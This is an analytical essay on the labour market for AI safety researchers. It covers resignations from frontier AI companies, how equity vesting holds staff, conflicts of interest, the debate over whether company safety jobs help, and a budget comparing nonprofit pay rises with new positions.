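Other people who left complained about how their companies worked day to day. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years. He said AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing between launches left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

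Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February. CNN (2026) quotes Sharma's letter, which describes "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but doesn't give a specific reason for leaving. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that the letter also mentions constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Anthropic thanked Sharma for the research but pointed out that Sharma had not been its head of safety.

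No one in these accounts gives pay as a reason for leaving. That is weak evidence about why people leave in general, because people who quit over principle are more likely to publish an essay about it than people who leave for a higher salary or a shorter commute.

Many people leave one frontier company for another. VKTR, a technology news site, reports that Dylan Scandinaro left safety research at Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Jan Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, after criticizing OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Prominent researchers outside safety also move between companies. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI and John Jumper left it for Anthropic within days of each other, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

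Researchers who leave an AI company to found an organization don't necessarily leave the industry. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives. A record of those departures that stopped after a year would have shown safety-minded people leaving a frontier company, but not that they were building another one.

### How equity holds people and later frees them

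Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any equity would have vested. New employees have to stay six months before any vests, Coxon says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is half the usual one-year wait.

If the $600,000 grant from the earlier example with four offers vests evenly over four years, the employee earns $12,500 of equity a month. If nothing vests until the end of the first six months, someone who leaves after four months gets no equity, but staying two more months brings $75,000. That is three times the normal rate for those two months. The table shows what the employee keeps and gives up by leaving at different times.

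| Time of leaving | Keeps, share price unchanged | Gives up, share price unchanged | Keeps, share price tripled | Gives up, share price tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $600,000 | $0 | $1,800,000 |
| 6 months | $75,000 | $525,000 | $225,000 | $1,575,000 |
| 2 years | $300,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 3½ years | $525,000 | $75,000 | $1,575,000 | $225,000 |

The equity in those columns is pay the employee hasn't yet earned, but a rising share price still makes it harder to leave. After two years, moving to the $200,000 nonprofit job means a pay cut of $265,000 a year if the price hasn't changed, and $565,000 if it has tripled. Companies can also grant more equity before the first grant runs out, so the employee may always have unearned equity to lose by leaving.

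The same rise in share value makes leaving more affordable. After two years, an employee whose shares have tripled owns $900,000 in shares. Before tax, that would cover the gap between the company's $315,000 salary and the nonprofit's $200,000 for nearly eight years. The financial incentive to stay is therefore probably strongest for people who joined recently and weakest for early employees, who have already earned most of their shares.

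Restrictions on selling are a weaker reason to stay than vesting, because people who leave usually keep the shares they have earned, though they can't use them for living expenses until they can sell. Options can make leaving harder, since many companies give people who leave only a few months to buy their shares, which takes cash. Anthropic's stock market listing offers a way to test whether lack of cash has been keeping people there. If it has, departures should rise as the limits on employee sales end.

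Equity also gives safety staff a financial interest in the products they assess. Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. After he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a commenter objected that people who evaluate a model shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if they find it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept the equity for the time being. His reasons included donations, family, and the freedom to fund independent projects later.

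An Anthropic employee commented that their equity hardly affected their decisions. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

Companies could avoid the conflict of interest by paying safety staff the same total in cash instead of shares. Carlsmith pointed out that paying them less would make capabilities jobs relatively more attractive. Cash would also make it easier for safety staff to leave, because they would have no unvested shares to lose. But they would miss the large gains on shares that let some people work independently afterwards.

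Those gains can also fund other people's work. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee said that the company matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in equity who donated the maximum would give $5 million and direct another $15 million from Anthropic. A later employee with $1 million in equity would give $250,000 and direct another $250,000.

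If much of this money goes to alignment, company pay could create jobs outside the companies. But the donors would share colleagues, information and a financial interest in Anthropic, so they might favor similar projects and neglect organizations that criticize the company. Funding from governments and from foundations with no ties to AI companies would reduce that risk.

### Whether a company job is a loss to the field

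In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asks company researchers whether they want to join "an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink". He says safety work at these companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release.

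Carlsmith had answered a similar objection a year earlier. Frontier companies can do some useful things better than others can, such as setting standards for testing dangerous models and providing credible evidence of danger. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and wrote "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case" after imagining the AI industry without the company. Carlsmith also argued that a particular safety job can do good even at a company that does harm overall.

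People on both sides of this disagreement fear AI, but they differ on how much one more safety researcher inside a company can change. Carlsmith puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and doesn't think Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, acknowledges that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Supporters of company jobs can take the lack of a plan as a reason to send more people, while critics can take it as a reason to stop building.

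Critics also doubt that a company in a race can be careful. Coxon told Axios that a company under that pressure has to "cut corners", though Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, responded to this kind of argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin, rejecting the idea that every company wishes it could slow down. Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic stopped, rivals who don't believe in the risks would be pleased and would find it easier to recruit. Karnofsky also argues that by staying in the race, Anthropic can develop cheap safety measures that those rivals might copy.

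Karnofsky's view of the rivals became harder to defend in September 2026, when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). But public statements are easy to make, and OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model only weeks before, according to Nolan.

Access is the strongest argument for company jobs, and Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Some work can also be done only inside a company. Carlsmith could write anywhere about how an AI system should behave, but only Anthropic can train Claude to follow what he writes. He admits that this work may matter less than it seems, because most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, however good the instructions are.

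Bengio offers company researchers the alternative of building safer AI elsewhere. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, has commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. This funding makes the alternative more realistic, but Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, so he isn't a neutral adviser.

Another objection is that employees can't publish or criticize freely. Academics who move to industry publish far less, and an employee may hold back even without a formal rule. Carlsmith negotiated terms before joining Anthropic. The company has to approve what Carlsmith writes about work done there, but Carlsmith can write freely about other subjects, including AI, while making clear that the views are personal. Carlsmith still expects some informal pressure and would see being unable to write enough as a strong reason to leave.

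Anthropic's staff do sometimes speak out about the dangers of AI. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". However, a new employee with no vested equity may feel less secure than these two team leads. It is also easier to agree that AI in general is dangerous than to accuse one's own employer of a specific failure.

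Quitting can attract more attention than publishing or criticizing a company internally. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the company heads' statements also contributed to. But the post was persuasive partly because Coxon had worked at two frontier companies, and a researcher can resign in protest only once or twice.

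The last objection is about who will remain outside the companies to check them. Benton doubts that governments will restrain AI development "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and lists groupthink and reluctance to criticize the company among the dangers. Carlsmith replies that safety researchers benefit from working near each other, and that this job was a better personal fit than the alternatives. The second point may be true of Carlsmith, but if hundreds of people each reason that way, too few may be left outside to check the companies.

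The size of that loss depends on how long people stay at the companies. Benton brings to METR knowledge of how a frontier company works that would be hard to get elsewhere. A researcher who spends three years at Anthropic and then ten at METR may do more for outside evaluation than one who never worked at a company. But a researcher who plans to leave and keeps waiting for the next shares to vest may never do any outside evaluation.

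## What employers and funders outside companies can do about pay

A funder who wants more alignment researchers to work outside companies will probably get more of them by paying for new jobs than by raising salaries, as long as nonprofits can fill the jobs and supervise the work. Matching a company's cash salary for 100 nonprofit researchers would cost about $30 million a year, enough for about 135 new jobs at present salaries. Employers and funders have also tried special government pay scales, joint posts, longer grants and free computing. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many researchers any of these kept out of companies.

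### Higher pay at nonprofits and in government

The evaluation nonprofit METR has come close to matching company salaries. In December 2025, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting listed $250,000 to $450,000 and a $21,000 referral bonus. By August 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* posting listed $286,000 to $503,000. The jobs differ somewhat, but pay appears to have risen 12% to 14% in eight months. The midpoint of the newer range is 93% of the midpoint of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers.

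These salaries may have made it easier for Joe Benton and Josh Engels to leave Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR, though neither is known to have moved for the money. To show that pay had an effect, METR would have to compare how many candidates accepted its offers before and after salaries rose.

The main risk is that nonprofits hire staff away from each other. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, has also raised its posted *Research Scientist* salary range, from $100,000–$175,000 in late 2025 to $120,000–$190,000 by April 2026. METR's lowest salary is still almost $100,000 above FAR.AI's highest, partly because FAR.AI hires remote workers in cheaper places. If a researcher leaves FAR.AI for METR, the number of researchers outside companies stays the same unless FAR.AI replaces them with someone who would otherwise have joined a company.

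Employers that pay researchers more also tend to pay other staff more. METR (2026) advertised a job managing its cloud systems at $285,548 to $428,581, so a budget that covers only researchers leaves out part of the cost.

Governments have less freedom to raise pay. The UK AI Security Institute pays more than ordinary civil service salaries by adding a "technical talent allowance". The top level in its *Misuse Red Team* posting of September 2026 pays £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. The employer's pension contribution, which depends only on the base, adds £21,600. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offers £250,000 to £270,000 in the same city.

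The allowance has helped the institute build a staff of about 100. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". But recruiting is still difficult, and people on a tour of duty may later leave for a company.

The scale has also not kept up with company pay. An institute posting from April 2025, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, listed the same total pay at every level as the present scale. The top base salary has since risen by £5,835, but the allowance has fallen by the same amount. The AI Security Institute's leaders evidently don't think the present scale is enough. In mid-2026 it advertised for someone to develop "non-standard reward approaches", and its *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* posting describes pay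 and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer.

Public-sector pay rules are a more likely reason for the institute's salary ceiling than a lack of money. If all 100 employees earned the top salary, pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, and the government has committed £360 million to the institute.

### Joint posts and placements inside companies

A joint post lets a university keep part of a researcher's time without matching a company's salary. One of Berkeley's 2026 AI graduates was joining both Amazon and the University of Chicago, though the terms aren't public. As an illustration, someone who split the week evenly between a university job at the 2021 average salary and the lowest-paid Alignment Science job at Anthropic would earn about $219,000, of which the university would pay $43,500.

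The university would also get only half of the researcher's time, and the researcher would have a financial interest in a company they might need to criticize. It isn't known whether joint posts keep people who would otherwise have left universities, or just give companies some of the time of people who would have stayed.

A dispute in Britain shows how serious the conflict of interest can be, although it involved a public body rather than a university. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, which invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI. Onwurah asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching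 Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too large to manage by having the person step out of particular decisions.

Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, avoided a similar problem by selling an early stake in Anthropic. The New York Times quotes him as calling the choice "expensive". Few researchers could afford to do the same, so requiring it would rule out many joint appointments.

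Researchers can also work inside a company while someone else pays them. METR has begun placing its own staff at frontier companies to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their AI agents, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* posting. This gives outsiders some of the access that attracts people to company jobs, without a company salary or shares. But the company can still limit what they see and can end the arrangement.

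### Grants, supervisors and computing power

Grants are the cheapest way to pay for a researcher's time. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of career changes and independent research. That is about $100,000 per person-year, less than half the cost of a new nonprofit job in the budget below.

Longer grants would reduce the insecurity that drives some independent researchers away, but on a fixed budget, switching from one-year to two-year grants halves the number of people who can start each year. A grant also doesn't provide a supervisor, and it may only postpone the search for a job. Some participants in MATS's spring 2024 extension, for example, still had no work five months after it ended.

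More supervisors would let nonprofits hire people they now turn away. In April 2026, FAR.AI advertised for a *Research Lead* (2026) to build a team, mentor its members and direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers. It is too early to know how many more researchers this will support. If the new lead comes from another nonprofit, the researchers they supervised there will lose their supervisor.

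With better information about candidates, employers could use existing supervisors' time more efficiently. Employers told MATS Research that they wanted each fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgment, speed, communication and independence. Some suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many people as a fellowship. At MATS's stipend rate, a trial would cost about $5,000 per candidate, but participants would produce less research. However, companies could also use the same evaluations to hire the best candidates first.

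Computing power for beginners is fairly cheap. Even if 100 MATS fellows all used their full allowance, the total would be $1.2 million. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that many organizations also donate credits for using AI models. Few fellows run short of computing power, so giving them more would probably keep hardly any of them from joining companies. Credits don't give access to a model's inner workings, and a researcher who depends on them may hesitate to criticize the donor.

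### A budget for 100 researchers

The budget compares two ways of spending the same money, raising the pay of 100 nonprofit researchers or creating new jobs at the old salary. It leaves equity aside and rests on four cost assumptions:

- Each nonprofit researcher earns $155,000, the middle of FAR.AI's range.
- The company pays $425,000 in cash, the middle of Anthropic's range.
- Payroll taxes and retirement contributions add 10% to salaries.
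- A new job costs another $50,000 a year for health insurance, office space, computing and recruitment.

The last two are guesses. Raising 100 people to a salary of *T* then costs 100 × (*T* − $155,000) × 1.1 a year, and each new job costs $155,000 × 1.1 + $50,000, or $220,500.

| | Half of company pay | All of company pay |
|---|---|---|
| New nonprofit salary | $212,500 | $425,000 |
| Yearly cost of the rise | $6.3 million | $29.7 million |
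| New jobs for the same money | 29 | 135 |
| Researchers kept from companies, weak response to pay | 4 | 10 |
| Researchers kept from companies, strong response to pay | 16 | 37 |

The last two rows use the earlier model of how researchers choose between two offers, again with *a* = −0.7, and with *b* = 0.3 for a weak response and *b* = 1 for a strong one. With a strong response, 42% of people with both offers choose the nonprofit at $155,000 and 50% choose it at $212,500. About 16% of those who accept the higher salary (eight of every 50) would have gone to the company at the lower one.

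These rows make the pay rise look more effective by assuming that all 100 researchers also have a company offer and that the nonprofits couldn't replace anyone who took it. If only 20 had an offer, the rise would keep a fifth as many people.

Even so, the new jobs do better if each one adds a researcher, whether researchers respond weakly or strongly to pay. The $6.3 million would add 29 people or keep at most 16, and the $29.7 million would add 135 or keep at most 37.

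The answer therefore depends mainly on how many of the new jobs add someone who would otherwise have worked at a company or left alignment. A job adds nobody if it stays empty, or if it goes to someone from another nonprofit that can't replace them. If only one new job in ten adds a researcher, spending the $6.3 million on jobs adds about three people, and raising pay to half the company level is better even if people respond weakly to pay. Raising pay to the full company level costs enough that the same money spent on new jobs would add 13 or 14 researchers at that rate, so which option is better depends on how strongly people respond to pay.

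The low figure is possible because supervisors are scarce. Suppose every four new researchers need one senior researcher, and the nonprofit has to pay that person the full $425,000. A team of five then costs about $1.4 million a year, so $6.3 million pays for four teams, or 20 people. That is only slightly more than the 16 people a pay rise could keep if researchers respond strongly to pay.

Raising pay from half the company level to the full level is poor value by comparison. It costs another $23.4 million a year and keeps at most 21 more researchers, or about $1.1 million for each, because most of the money goes to people who would have worked at the nonprofit anyway.

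The budget is based on the number of people hired and doesn't account for their ability. Higher pay could be worth more than the budget indicates if it attracts a few senior researchers who can supervise others, while new jobs at $155,000 might go to weaker candidates. A nonprofit that can't hire supervisors at its current salaries may need to raise pay for those jobs before it creates junior ones.

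Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) puts total spending on AI safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, matching company cash pay for 100 researchers would take a tenth of it.

### The argument over high salaries

Nonprofits and their funders disagree about whether to compete on pay. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, understands that "you have to pay to play". Kidd also said MATS pays its staff far less than METR does, and wasn't sure this was right.

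Much of the argument comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible through donations and careers and has supplied many of the field's staff and donors. In an older debate under *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why*, one commenter worried that these jobs combined good pay, good benefits and more impact, when one or two of those would be enough to attract people. The commenter excepted computer scientists, who can easily find better-paid work. Another replied that a fast-growing company like the early Google would never cut salaries to make its jobs less attractive, because it would lose more in talent than it saved.

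Fairness to staff is a separate argument for higher pay. Two people may do similar safety research in the same city for $155,000 and $425,000, and the lower-paid one may have a family to support. The first commenter doubted that what staff deserve is the right question, because higher salaries leave a nonprofit less money for the people it is meant to help. That objection is stronger for a charity that could spend the money on medicine than for a research group whose main expense is researchers. But donors can ask whether the same money would produce more research if it paid for more people instead of higher salaries.

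Critics also fear that high pay will attract people who care less about the mission. A commenter under *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* argued that accepting a low salary is a poor test of commitment, and that recruiters should look directly for traits such as a willingness to question one's own motives. The commenter cited research finding only a weak link between being willing to give to others and wanting to help as effectively as possible. Low pay also selects for people with savings and no dependents, however committed they are. But assessing such traits directly is difficult because applicants learn what interviewers want to hear.

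The strongest objection to large raises may be their effect on the rest of the sector. A wealthy funder can let one nonprofit outbid smaller ones, which then have to find more money or lose staff. A nonprofit could limit raises to people with company offers, but that would encourage staff to seek offers and would mean paying colleagues differently for the same work. Raising the lowest salaries across several nonprofits at once would cause less poaching, though it would cost more than raising pay at one.

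Some of the money for higher salaries may come from donations by AI company employees as they sell their shares. A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (December 2025) warned that such donations would increase conflicts of interest. A nonprofit that used them to compete with Anthropic could end up depending on Anthropic's share price.

### What programs should publish

Funders can't tell whether these measures work unless training programs report where their alumni were before and after a change in pay, grants or vacancies. Even a basic figure can hide what a funder needs to know, since the 80% of MATS alumni in AI safety include independent researchers living on grants. For each cohort, a program should publish:

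- how many people started and finished, how many it traced, and how many it couldn't trace
- where alumni worked 12 and 36 months after the program, with separate figures for frontier companies, other companies, nonprofits, government, PhDs, other university posts, grants and people without work
- how many did alignment research, capabilities work, both or neither, with definitions set in advance
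- how many had moved from another employer in the field, and of what type, so that nonprofits hiring from each other don't look like growth
- how many had both a company offer and an offer from elsewhere, which they accepted, and the range of cash pay, equity and contract length, combining small cohorts to protect privacy.
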